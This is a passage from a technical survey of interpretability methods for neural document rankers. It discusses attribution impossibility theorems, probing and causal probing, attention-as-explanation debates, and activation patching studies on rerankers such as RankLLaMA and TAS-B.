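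The theorem also needs two assumptions about the model:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave in any chosen way inside that neighbourhood and follow straight lines outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size can do this.

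Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the score rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the attributions and decides, perhaps with the help of a coin, whether to reject the null hypothesis. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both refer to the model on which the user's rule does worst. The theorem says that for every possible rule,

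specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A user who ignores the attributions and rejects the null hypothesis 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3, which add up to 1. A perfect test would reach 2. Attributions are "no better than random guessing" in the worst-case sense that no rule for interpreting them is guaranteed to exceed a sum of 1 on every model, although a rule may work well on some models.

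The proof constructs two models that differ in the property the user is asking about. Suppose the feature is page length, the page has 1,000 words, and the baseline is an empty page with a score of 0. Under the first ranker, the score rises steadily and reaches 1 at 1,000 words. Under the second, it climbs to 1.1 at 900 words and then declines, passing through 1 at 1,000 words. Both scores go from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the page, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both cases. Yet adding a paragraph to the page raises its score under the first ranker and lowers it under the second. A rule that uses only the attribution must reject "longer is better" with the same probability p for both rankers, so its specificity is at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p.

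The same construction works for any behaviour near the page and any attribution, because the score can rise or fall by whatever amount is needed between the page and the baseline. When there are many features, the proof uses models that respond to only one of them, and linearity ensures that that feature's attribution is the same as in the one-feature case.

A positive attribution therefore doesn't show that increasing the feature would increase the score, and an attribution of zero doesn't show that the feature has no effect. People do draw these conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the study's measure of patient survival.

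The theorem applies most directly to rankers built on numeric features such as length or BM25 scores. A feature that only records whether a word is present has no continuous range, so the argument for such features relies on examples like f, g and h.

A worst-case theorem could matter little in practice if trained networks rarely resemble the worst case. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded how the output changed, and tested whether the attributions predicted the change. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, probably because they describe the model's behaviour near the input, but on images every method was close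 to chance. None of the networks ranked documents, so we can only guess how well the methods would do on a cross-encoder.

### Asking the model directly

The paper also has a constructive half. Once the user has stated the question precisely, running the model repeatedly can answer it. Suppose someone wants to know whether a model reacts to a feature at all within some range. They pick n values at random from that range, run the model on each, and report a reaction if any output moves by more than a threshold ε. If the range has width δ and the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, the test never reports a reaction that isn't there, and it detects a real one with probability

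1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs are enough for a 92% detection rate. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features with the same settings require roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%.

Questions about words often take less computation to answer. Running the model once more with a term deleted distinguishes f, g and h. Someone who wants to know whether a page would stay in the top ten without its brand name can remove the name and rank the page again. An exact Shapley calculation includes that run but averages its result with all the others.

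### Correlated features and retraining

The results so far concern one fixed model. A further problem appears when a company retrains its ranker, which search companies do regularly. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features by importance can have all of these properties when features are correlated:

- **Faithful:** if one feature has a higher attribution than another in a given model, it ranks higher.
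- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking decides every pair, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to a total.)

The short proof assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, some training runs produce a model that relies more on one and other runs produce a model that relies more on the other. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. For example, a group might contain BM25 computed on a page's title and BM25 computed on its body. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say the title above the body, and a stable ranking must keep that order for every model. But some training run produces a model in which the body has the higher attribution, so the ranking is unfaithful for that model. Caraker and colleagues also verified the argument in the proof-checking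 language Lean.

When two features are interchangeable, the order of their attribution scores reverses between two training runs about half the time. Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets, and they think the true share is higher because their test often misses instability. The size of the gap between the two features' scores is less certain. For gradient-boosted trees, an ensemble of decision trees common in search, their formula predicts that one of two features with a correlation of 0.9 gets about 5.3 times the importance of the other, but they measured a factor of about 2 with the simplest trees.

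The theorem covers only the overall importance of features in a model, compared across training runs. For a single model, a ranking can be both faithful and complete. "Faithful" means only that the ranking agrees with the attribution scores, whether or not those scores are accurate. The theorem doesn't apply if the features are uncorrelated, if training always produces the same model, or if the training procedure has a built-in bias toward one feature.

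Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. They average attributions over at least 25 retrained models, which brings reversals below 1% and leaves interchangeable features tied. The averaged scores describe what the training procedure tends to produce, so they suit general claims such as "title matches matter more than link counts", but an engineer debugging a deployed ranker needs the scores for that ranker.

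### Which explanation is better?

A common test of attribution quality, called Deletion, removes the features with the highest attributions first and records how fast the output falls. Sundararajan and colleagues were sceptical of such tests in 2017, since the output might fall because the removed features mattered or because the damaged input was unlike anything in the network's training data. They turned to axioms because they could not find an empirical test that distinguished a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or an unnatural input.

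The result also depends on what replaces the removed feature. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ran the Deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, using over 2,000 photographs and a standard image classifier. They tried replacements such as black pixels, the average colour, noise and shuffled pixels. The order of the methods changed substantially with the replacement, and this also happened with a transformer.

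Even for a linear model, which feature appears more important can depend on how we change the inputs. Suppose a ranker's score is x₁ + 3x₂, and a document has x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 1. Replacing x₁ with zero lowers the score by 6 and replacing x₂ with zero lowers it by 3, so x₁ appears more important. If we instead add random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature separately, the score changes by 0.5 on average for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂, so x₂ appears more important. Picard and colleagues proved that, for linear models, integrated gradients are among the best methods under the first kind of change and plain gradients are among the best under the second.

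Insertion, the reverse test, starts from a blank input and adds the most important features first. Its results depended much less on the choice of replacement, but Picard and colleagues think this stability is misleading because about 80% of the Insertion score came from images that were still unlike anything in the training data. They also found a trade-off among existing replacements, since those that removed more information pushed the images further from normal ones. These experiments used images, but testing a text ranker involves a similar choice between deleting a word, masking it and substituting padding.

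Even with the replacement fixed, different criteria can prefer different explanations. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this for three common criteria:

- **Infidelity** compares the attributions with the actual changes in the score when features change. Lower is better.
- **Sufficiency** measures how much the score drops if only the top features remain. Lower is better.
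- **Comprehensiveness** measures how much the score drops if the top features are removed. Higher is better.

The proof is a single numerical example. A model has four features and a score of 20, and removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The proof compares three sets of attributions, counting the two highest-scoring features in each as the top features.

| Attributions | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
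|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different row does best on each criterion. The first row exactly matches the effect of deleting each feature on its own, but its top two features alone give a score of only 1, because the features work in combination.

You et al. found a similar reversal in real language models when they compared two versions of LRP on BERT models trained to recognise whether a review is positive. One version agreed better with the effects of deleting single words, and the other did better on Insertion and Deletion tests.

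Shanklin and colleagues argue that a better metric won't settle these disagreements, because a list of attributions doesn't specify how it should be interpreted. It could predict what happens when one feature changes, or it could mean that the top features would be enough by themselves. Their example is US loan refusals, where the lender must state the main reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only in combination, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each feature in the combination, so a notice limited to two reasons would list missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either feature in the combination would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. The same problem arises with ranker f. Single deletions have the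 opposite weakness. If a penalty applies when either of two problems is present, and the applicant has both, single deletions credit the penalty to neither, as with ranker h.

### The case for attribution

Some defenders accept most of this criticism but draw a milder conclusion. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare attributions to statistics such as averages and p-values, which reduce something complicated to a few numbers. People often misread p-values, but p-values have a correct interpretation that statisticians can teach. Bordt and colleagues think most attribution methods do not yet have one. "Which features are important?" is too vague a question, and the methods' results differ so much that they can't all be measuring the same thing. They recommend designing each explanation to answer a specific question,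 which is close to what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

Sarpong and Commey similarly hold that attributions are meaningful only relative to the assumptions behind them, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. The checklist would let readers see which baseline and value function produced the scores, though it would not make f and g distinguishable.

The stronger defence is that attributions have helped people find real errors. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule will be active against a biological target. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers traced this to the network's design, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so the network could not tell these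 atoms apart. They also found that the word "charles" pushed a model that classifies questions by the type of answer they need towards "yes or no".

*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) used integrated gradients on question-answering models and found that important words in the question often received tiny attributions. The researchers used this weakness to write altered questions that would make the models fail. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), contractors tried to rewrite texts so that a classifier would miss what it was supposed to catch. Their editing tool highlighted the words with the largest gradients and suggested replacement words, sorted by how much they lowered the classifier's score. We therefore can't credit any success to the highlighting alone.

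These uses are consistent with the theorems. The attributions raised a suspicion, which someone could then test by inspecting the network's design or altering its inputs. A suspicion can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, as long as it is easy to check. The odd treatment of titles that Yüksel and Kamps noticed in a dense retriever is a lead of this kind.

Attributions can miss the cause of an error, however, if that cause is absent from the input. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an image classifier that learned to recognise sheep by a patch the researchers had added to the training pictures. It often labelled sheep without the patch as cows. Grad-CAM, which highlights the influential regions of an image, could not reveal the reason because the patch wasn't in the picture. A ranker could fail in the same way. If it had learned to reward the phrase "official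 site", it would rank a relevant page without the phrase too low, and the attributions for that page would not show why. The phrase might appear in the attributions for higher-ranked pages.

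## Reading the internals without intervening: attention patterns and probes

Attribution scores don't show how a ranker computes its score. The simplest way to investigate this is to run the network as usual, record its activations or attention weights, and compare them with a quantity we already understand, such as the number of query words in each document. A correlation can suggest what the ranker computes, but the network may contain that information without using it.

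### Training and checking a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a ranker represents how many query words a document contains. We run it on several thousand query-document pairs, save one layer's vector for each pair, and count the matching words ourselves. Then we train a probe, usually a linear regression, to predict the counts from the vectors, and test it on new pairs. The ranker stays unchanged. Repeating this for every layer shows which layer's vectors predict the count most accurately.

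For numeric properties, the usual measure of success is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true value, ŷ is the probe's prediction and ȳ is the average of the true values. If the true counts are 1, 2 and 3 and the probe predicts 1.5, 2 and 2.5, the squared errors add up to 0.5. Always guessing the average would give 2, so R² is 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does worse than guessing the average has a negative R².

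A probe's high accuracy may reflect what the probe learned more than what the network learned. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, so that "Quebec" might count as a verb in every sentence. A probe can predict these labels only by memorising them. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. On ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, a linear probe identified 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer identified 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's slightly higher accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes.

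Belinkov points out in *Probing Classifiers* (2021) that control tasks work best for properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences. The same difficulty arises in search, where most properties of interest belong to a query-document pair. Researchers can instead train the same probe on a copy of the network with random parameters. Probes often do surprisingly well even on this copy, so researchers need that score as a baseline.

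Even a well-controlled probe doesn't show that the network uses the property it predicts. Suppose a ranker's final vector has two entries, the number of matching words and the document's length, and the score is the first entry. A probe can predict the length perfectly, although the length has no effect on the score. Belinkov describes a similar result in trained networks, where a property had the same value in every training example, so it was useless for the task, yet a probe could still predict it from the network's activations.

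### Probing language-model rerankers

Chowdhury, Nijasure and Allan (2025), in *Probing Ranking LLMs*, looked for 19 hand-made ranking features in four pointwise rerankers: the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of RankLLaMA, and two rerankers they trained from Llama 3.1 and Pythia. They took 500 MS MARCO queries with 100 documents each, averaged each layer's activations over all tokens, and trained a separate linear probe for each feature and layer. The table shows some results for the smaller RankLLaMA. "Found" means R² exceeded 0.85 in at least one layer.

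| Feature | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Covered query terms | How many query terms the document contains | Found |
| Covered query term ratio | The share of query terms it contains | Found |
| Mean of TF/length | Term frequency divided by document length, averaged over the query terms | Found |
| Variance of TF × IDF | How much this product varies between query terms | Found |
| Sum of TF/length | The same quantity as the mean, but added up | Not found |
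| Document length | Length of the passage | Not found |
| BM25 score | The classical ranking score | Not found |

The other three rerankers gave similar results (R² of 0.95 to 0.98 for the two coverage features). Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the missing features, in their present form, are unimportant to the rerankers. That seems too strong, because the sum can be calculated from features that the probes did find. If a document contains 3 of a query's 4 terms, the count is 3 and the ratio is 0.75. Dividing the count by the ratio gives the query's length, and multiplying the mean by that length gives the sum. A linear probe can't multiply features together, so it can miss the sum even when the activations encode everything needed to calculate it. Many of the missing features also had a negative R², which Chowdhury and colleagues interpret as a negative correlation with the activations.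 But a linear probe can handle negative correlations by using negative weights, so a negative R² means only that its predictions were poor.

The result for BM25 also depends on their choice to compute IDF over only the 100 documents that BM25 had retrieved for each query. Query terms are common in such a set, so their IDF is much lower than in the full collection. The probes therefore tested for an unusual version of BM25, and their failure doesn't rule out that the rerankers compute something like the ordinary one.

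The probes fitted the sum of three of the features well, but they also fitted its square and its cube, so the positive results don't show which of these the network computes, if any. For the larger RankLLaMA, probes could recover some features, such as document length, on MS MARCO but not on scientific documents, which Chowdhury and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

Chowdhury and colleagues used integrated gradients to estimate how much the neurons the probes identified contribute to nDCG. The groups of neurons ranked in the 95th percentile in 79 of 100 cases for the smaller RankLLaMA and 84 of 100 for the larger. This makes it more likely that the reranker uses these neurons, but a neuron can matter for a reason other than the feature it correlates with. Chowdhury and colleagues call the study mechanistic in the paper's subtitle, but they also say that probes reveal correlations, not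 causes, and recommend ablation as a further check.

### Removing a property and ranking again

Causal probing tests whether a network uses a property by removing it from the activations and measuring how much performance drops. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced the idea for language models. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes the full test in four steps. The researcher checks that the property is present, removes it and measures the drop in performance, compares this with the drop from removing the same amount of random information, and adds the property back to see whether performance recovers.

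For a numeric property, the removal takes only a little linear algebra. Let each row of the matrix X be an activation vector and let y list the property's values, with all averages shifted to zero. The vector v = Xᵀy is the direction in which the activations vary together with the property. The matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / (vᵀv)

removes that direction from every activation and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. Since Pv = 0, the covariance between the new activations and the property is (XP)ᵀy = PXᵀy = Pv = 0. No linear probe can then do better than guessing the average.

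In *Causal Probing for Dual Encoders*, Wallat, Hinrichs and Anand (2024) applied causal probing to TCT-ColBERT, a 12-layer bi-encoder. They removed each of six properties from one layer at a time and measured nDCG on TREC Deep Learning queries.

| Property | Layer where probes read it best | Effect of removal on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Term importance, a relative of IDF | 7 | Worse, mainly at layer 9 |
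| BM25 score | 9 | Worse, mainly at layer 9 |
| Question type (such as person or place) | 10 | Worse, mainly at layer 10 |
| Named entities | 4 | Worse at almost every layer |
| Similarity in meaning | 8 | No substantial effect |
| Coreference (such as "she" for a named person) | 4 | No substantial effect |

Probes could decode all six properties, but removing two of them hardly affected the ranking. Removing any property from the last layer also had little effect, perhaps because the network has already combined the information into another form by that point.

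Removing BM25 information made the ranking worse, and general damage from the removal is unlikely to be the reason. Wallat and colleagues removed one direction for BM25 and one for similarity in meaning, and only removing the BM25 direction hurt the ranking. The evidence for named entities is weaker because they had to remove eight directions at once, and some of the information still remained. They also removed random directions as a control, but they report the effect on the probes and not on the ranking.

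It is surprising that similarity in meaning seems not to matter, since bi-encoders are supposed to match by meaning. The design of the probe may explain this. Wallat and colleagues averaged the query's vector q and the passage's vector p and trained the probe on the average. A linear probe with weights w then computes

w · (q + p) / 2 = (w · q) / 2 + (w · p) / 2

The probe's output is one number from the query plus one number from the passage, so it can't measure whether the two texts match. When the probe predicts BM25, it must rely on features such as the rarity of the query's words or the length of the passage. When it predicts similarity in meaning, it must miss most of what makes two texts similar, and removing its direction leaves most of the model's comparison of the texts intact. The experiment therefore supports the narrower conclusion that TCT-ColBERT uses some information correlated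 with BM25.

The method also removes only what a linear probe can detect. After Wallat and colleagues removed term importance, a nonlinear probe could still predict it almost as well as before, so later layers of the network, which are also nonlinear, may still be able to use it. The method can also remove too much, since anything correlated with the property may disappear with it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes measuring both problems with separate probes that check whether the target property is gone and whether other properties are unchanged.

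### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights seem easier to interpret than activations because they show how strongly each position draws on every other. Until 2019, researchers often presented them as explanations by highlighting the words with the largest weights. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*, using models with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word. In one negative film review, the model gave a high weight to "waste", but Jain and Wallace found other weights that favoured "was" and left the prediction unchanged. Across film reviews, the correlation between attention weights and gradient-based importance was only about 0.37 (Kendall's tau).

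The output of an attention layer is a weighted average, so very different weights can produce the same result. If two positions have identical value vectors, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same average as 0.1 and 0.9. In a recurrent network, each position's vector also contains information about neighbouring words, so a weight on "was" may partly be a weight on "waste". In simpler networks that processed each word separately, the correlation for film reviews rose to about 0.65.

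Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the finding of weak correlations but objected that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights for one text at a time, without training any network to produce them. They also showed that some of the tasks barely needed attention. On one news dataset, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.960 with equal weights for all words and 0.964 with learned weights. In another test, they fed fixed weights into a simpler network that saw each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to attend differently. The original weights therefore contained information about which words were useful. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can provide an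 explanation without being the only possible one.

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side of the debate over attention as explanation, while Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argued that the formal case against it was mistaken. In practice, many researchers now change or remove attention heads instead. Kadem and Zheng (2026) trace this history in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* and consider attention patterns useful for forming hypotheses, which interventions can then test.

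### What fine-tuning changes in a reranker

Developers usually turn a language model into a reranker with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Instead of changing a large weight matrix W directly, LoRA keeps it fixed and learns a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

B is tall and thin and A is short and wide, so a rank-32 correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 262,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. Since the original model stays intact, researchers can switch off the corrections in one part of the network and see how the ranking changes.

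Nijasure, Chowdhury and Allan (2025), in *How Relevance Emerges*, did this with three language models and found that even rank-1 corrections were enough for good ranking. For Llama 3.1, nDCG@10 on the 2019 TREC queries was 0.766 with all corrections, 0.599 with only those in the attention layers, 0.434 with only those in the feed-forward layers, and 0.186 with none. The attention corrections seem to matter more in this model, but a model trained with only feed-forward corrections from the start reached 0.750, about 98% of the full result. The first experiment therefore shows how much each type of layer contributed in one trained model, and training can produce a different balance. In the model with only feed-forward corrections, keeping just those in layers 5 to 15 still gave 0.668.

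Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026), in *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, examined RankLLaMA's attention corrections more closely. In "keep" experiments, they switched off all attention corrections except those in one head, layer or group of layers. In "omit" experiments, they switched off only the corrections in the chosen part. They left the feed-forward corrections on throughout. Each of the 50 queries had one relevant document and 99 random ones. On this easy test, the original language model had an nDCG of 0.199 and the finished reranker 0.911.

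In both experiments, attention corrections mattered most in layers 10 to 18. Keeping them in a group of six layers from this region raised nDCG by more than 0.4 over the original model, over half of the total gain. However, the original model has no feed-forward corrections, so part of that gain must come from them. Feed-forward corrections alone more than doubled nDCG@10 in Nijasure and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3.1. The omit experiments avoid this problem, and their largest losses were also in the middle layers.

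Perlman and colleagues then calculated the shares of each head's attention that go to rare words, to identical words, and from the document to the query. They left out attention to the first token, which receives a large share regardless of the text. Fine-tuning increased attention to rare words in layers 8 to 19 and attention from the document to the query in layers 8 to 22, while attention between identical words mostly fell from layer 11 onward.

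The comparison between the two sets of results used overlapping groups of six layers. Groups with a larger increase in attention to rare words tended to give better rankings in the keep experiments, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The correlation was also 0.92 for attention from document words to the same word in the query, 0.71 for attention from the document to the query, and 0.37 for attention between identical words.

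These correlations are high, but the groups of six layers overlap, and 32 layers contain only five separate groups, so the correlations provide far less independent evidence than the number of groups suggests. Anything that peaks in the middle layers would also correlate well with the ranking gains. "Rare" is a loose label because the threshold excludes only about 180 very common words. The heads might simply learn to pay more attention to content words than to words like "the". Perlman and colleagues call their account "correlational" and say that establishing a mechanism would require causal interventions. Their experiments do switch off corrections, but this removes all of a correction's effects, including any unrelated to rare words.

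### Ranking documents by attention

Attention weights can be useful even if they don't explain a model's output. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, used them to rank documents directly. They put all the candidate documents in one prompt, followed by the query, and scored each document by the attention it receives from the query:

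score_h(q, d) = (1 / |q|) Σ_{t in q} Σ_{u in d} A_h(t → u)

Here A_h(t → u) is the weight that head h gives to document token u when it updates query token t, and |q| is the number of query tokens. If a head's weights on document A's tokens sum to 0.30 for the first token of a two-token query and 0.10 for the second, document A's score for that head is 0.20. The final score is the average over a few selected heads.

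Some documents attract attention whatever the query is, so Zhang and colleagues subtract the score that each document gets when the query is just "N/A". Suppose document A has a raw score of 0.20 and an "N/A" score of 0.05, while document B has a raw score of 0.25 and an "N/A" score of 0.15. After the subtraction, A ranks above B, with 0.15 to B's 0.10.

One method selects the attention heads that attend most to documents already labelled as relevant, using fewer than 100 labelled examples. Ranking with 16 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B gave an average nDCG@10 of 0.497 over eleven collections, compared with 0.485 for all the heads and 0.384 for BM25. Disabling the top 32 heads left the model almost unable to find a fact hidden in a long text, which is causal evidence that the model uses these heads to find information.

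*Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) proves that one head can give a relevant document more attention than another head does, yet separate it less well from irrelevant ones. For example, a head that gives 0.4 to the relevant document and 0.5 to a distractor ranks them in the wrong order, while one that gives them 0.2 and 0.02 ranks them correctly. Tian, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *ReAttn*, found that attention also favours documents that merely repeat the query's words. They reduced the weight of query words that occur in many of the candidates, much as IDF would, and rewarded documents in which attention is spread over more words. Together, the changes raised the average for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.500 to 0.509.

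The best recent results come from models trained to rank this way. In *RE3RANK* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026), a language model first writes its reasoning about the question and the candidates. A second model then scores each candidate by the attention it receives from the words of this reasoning in two heads. With 4 billion parameters per model, the system reached an average nDCG@10 of 0.822 on nine benchmarks, 0.031 above the strongest competitor. The attention is the relevance score by design, so it can't also explain that score. The open question is how the earlier layers make these two heads attend to the right documents.

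A ranking computed from an ordinary language model's attention heads can differ greatly from the ranking the model writes when asked. Zhang and colleagues prompted Llama 3.2 3B to write out a ranking, and its average nDCG@10 was 0.390 at best, hardly better than BM25. Ranking by the attention of selected heads in the same model gave 0.485. The heads clearly contain relevance information, but most of it doesn't reach the written ranking, so their attention would poorly explain why the model put one document above another in that ranking.

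## Swapping activations to find where a ranking signal is carried

A ranker's activations can contain relevance information that never affects its output. The standard way to test whether a particular activation affects the score is activation patching, which copies the activation from one run of the ranker into another and measures how much the score changes.

### The procedure

The two Quebec documents make a good pair for the query "Quebec". They are equally long and differ at only one position, where A repeats "Quebec" and B has "It", which makes them a minimal pair. The test takes three runs:

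1. Run the ranker on A, record the score and save every activation.
2. Run the ranker on B and record the score.
3. Run the ranker on B again, but replace one activation with the saved one from A. Later layers compute their outputs as usual from the altered values.

The researcher repeats the third run for each activation of interest. It might be the residual stream at one token position, the output of a whole attention or feed-forward layer, or the output of a single head. The usual measure of the effect is

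effect = (patched − low) / (high − low)

where "low" and "high" are the original scores of the two documents. To use invented scores, suppose A scores 5.0 and B scores 4.0. If copying one head's output from A raises B's score to 4.6, that head has an effect of 0.6. A head that leaves the score at 4.0 has an effect of 0, and one that lowers it to 3.9 has an effect of −0.1.

Copying the residual stream at every position at once is a useful check on the code. The effect should always be 1, because the rest of the run is then identical to the run on A. The effects of individual heads don't have to add up to 1, since the outputs of later heads depend on those of earlier heads.

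### Choosing the pair and the measure

Real documents rarely come in minimal pairs, so researchers have to make them. In *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024) took the query "average snowfall nyc" and a document that read "The average snowfall is 75 cm per year in NYC." They added "snowfall" to the end of one copy of the document and the filler word "a" to the end of the other. The filler kept both copies the same length in tokens, so length could not explain a difference in score.

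Chen and colleagues also found that, for some queries, the same added word raised the score more at the start of a document than at the end. They suspect that the ranker learned this from its training data, in which titles come first. Yüksel and Kamps raised a similar possibility about the dense retriever they studied.

There is an effect to trace only if the added word changes the score. For the query "What is the acceptance rate at Wellesley?", adding "Wellesley" should raise the score considerably, while adding "the" may hardly change it. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the 100 queries, out of about 6,800, whose scores changed most. This selection gives a clear signal, but the results describe the queries to which the ranker responds most strongly, and those may not be typical.

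The measure itself can mislead when the two scores are close. If A scores 4.05 and B scores 4.00, a head that raises B's score by 0.2 has an effect of 4. Averaged with nine pairs in which the head has an effect of 0.1, this single pair raises the average to 0.49. Polyakov, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Towards Best Practices of Axiomatic Activation Patching in Information Retrieval*, introduced an alternative:

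effect = (patched − low) / √(1 + (high − low)²)

The same head now has an effect of 0.20, so the pair no longer dominates the average. However, fully restoring a one-point gap gives an effect of only 0.71, and fully restoring a 0.1-point gap gives about 0.1. The values therefore depend on the scale of the ranker's scores, so we can't easily compare them between rankers.

Another problem arises when the added word lowers the score. Suppose a document scores 4.0 with the filler and 3.8 with the query term, and copying a head's output lowers the score from 4.0 to 3.9. The usual formula gives (−0.1) / (−0.2) = 0.5, so the head appears to raise the score. Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025), in *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, ran into this problem with data on which the ranker didn't consistently follow the axiom they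 were testing. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found little agreement in the literature on similar choices in language model research.

### Term frequency in TAS-B

Chen and colleagues were the first to apply activation patching to a retriever. In TAS-B, a bi-encoder with six layers of 12 heads each, they looked for the parts that make the model prefer documents with more occurrences of a query term (the axiom TFC1). They built two sets of document pairs, each with 100 queries and 100 documents per query. In the injection set, one copy of each document gains a query term and the other gains filler. In the replacement set, the original document is the high-scoring version, and filler replaces every occurrence of the term in the other copy.

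The first experiment patched the residual stream at one token position at a time. In the injection set, patching affected the score at the added word and at earlier occurrences of the same word. In layers 4 and 5, the last two, the effect moved to the CLS position, from which TAS-B takes the document's vector. Part of this pattern is unavoidable because two properly aligned documents differ only at the added word before the first layer, and only CLS can affect the score after the last. The difference therefore has to move from the added word to CLS, and the experiment could only show when it reaches CLS and which other words it passes through.

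Patching single heads identified four (0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8) whose copied outputs fully restored the higher score or exceeded it. Performance fell significantly when Chen and colleagues ablated these heads, whether they set the outputs to zero or to an average over each query's documents.

In heads 0.9 and 1.6, the added word attends mainly to other occurrences of itself. Heads 2.3 and 3.8 don't show this pattern, and no single type of token explains most of their effect. Chen and colleagues suggest that the two early heads detect the repetition and that the later heads combine this information with other signs of relevance. They did not test whether the later heads use the early heads' output.

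TAS-B encodes the document separately from the query, so none of these heads can count query terms as such. At most, they can detect that the document repeats a word. The repetition changes the document's vector, which should bring it closer to the vectors of queries about that word.

The four heads had a large effect on the 10% of documents that ranked highest for each query and almost none on the lowest 10%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads amplify existing signs of relevance but don't indicate relevance on their own. A simpler explanation may be that low-ranked documents are less likely to already contain the added word, and without an earlier occurrence there is no repetition to detect.

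In the replacement set, patching the positions of the replaced words improved the score considerably, but no individual head stood out. Chen and colleagues thought this might also be because the heads only amplify. van Marken and Petcu (2025), in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, later found that the replacements had altered only 1,029 documents, about 10% of the set. The other pairs contained two identical copies, so there was no difference to trace and the measure divided by zero. The failure to find important heads in this set is therefore very little evidence about TAS-B.

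### What two reproductions found

Savolainen and colleagues repeated the injection experiment with the dataset from the original study and found the same four heads. But when they added the word at the start of the document, all heads had effects close to zero, and three of the four had the lowest effects of any head.

Savolainen and colleagues then tested TAS-B on Spanish and Chinese versions of MS MARCO. The pattern across token positions was similar to the English one, with the effect moving from the added word to CLS. No attention head had a large effect in either language, possibly because the model learned from English text. They take the results to mean that the location of term-frequency information generalises across languages. But the difference between two documents must start at the added word and end at CLS in any language, so the lack of heads with a large effect seems more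 informative. It suggests that TAS-B handles repeated words differently outside English.

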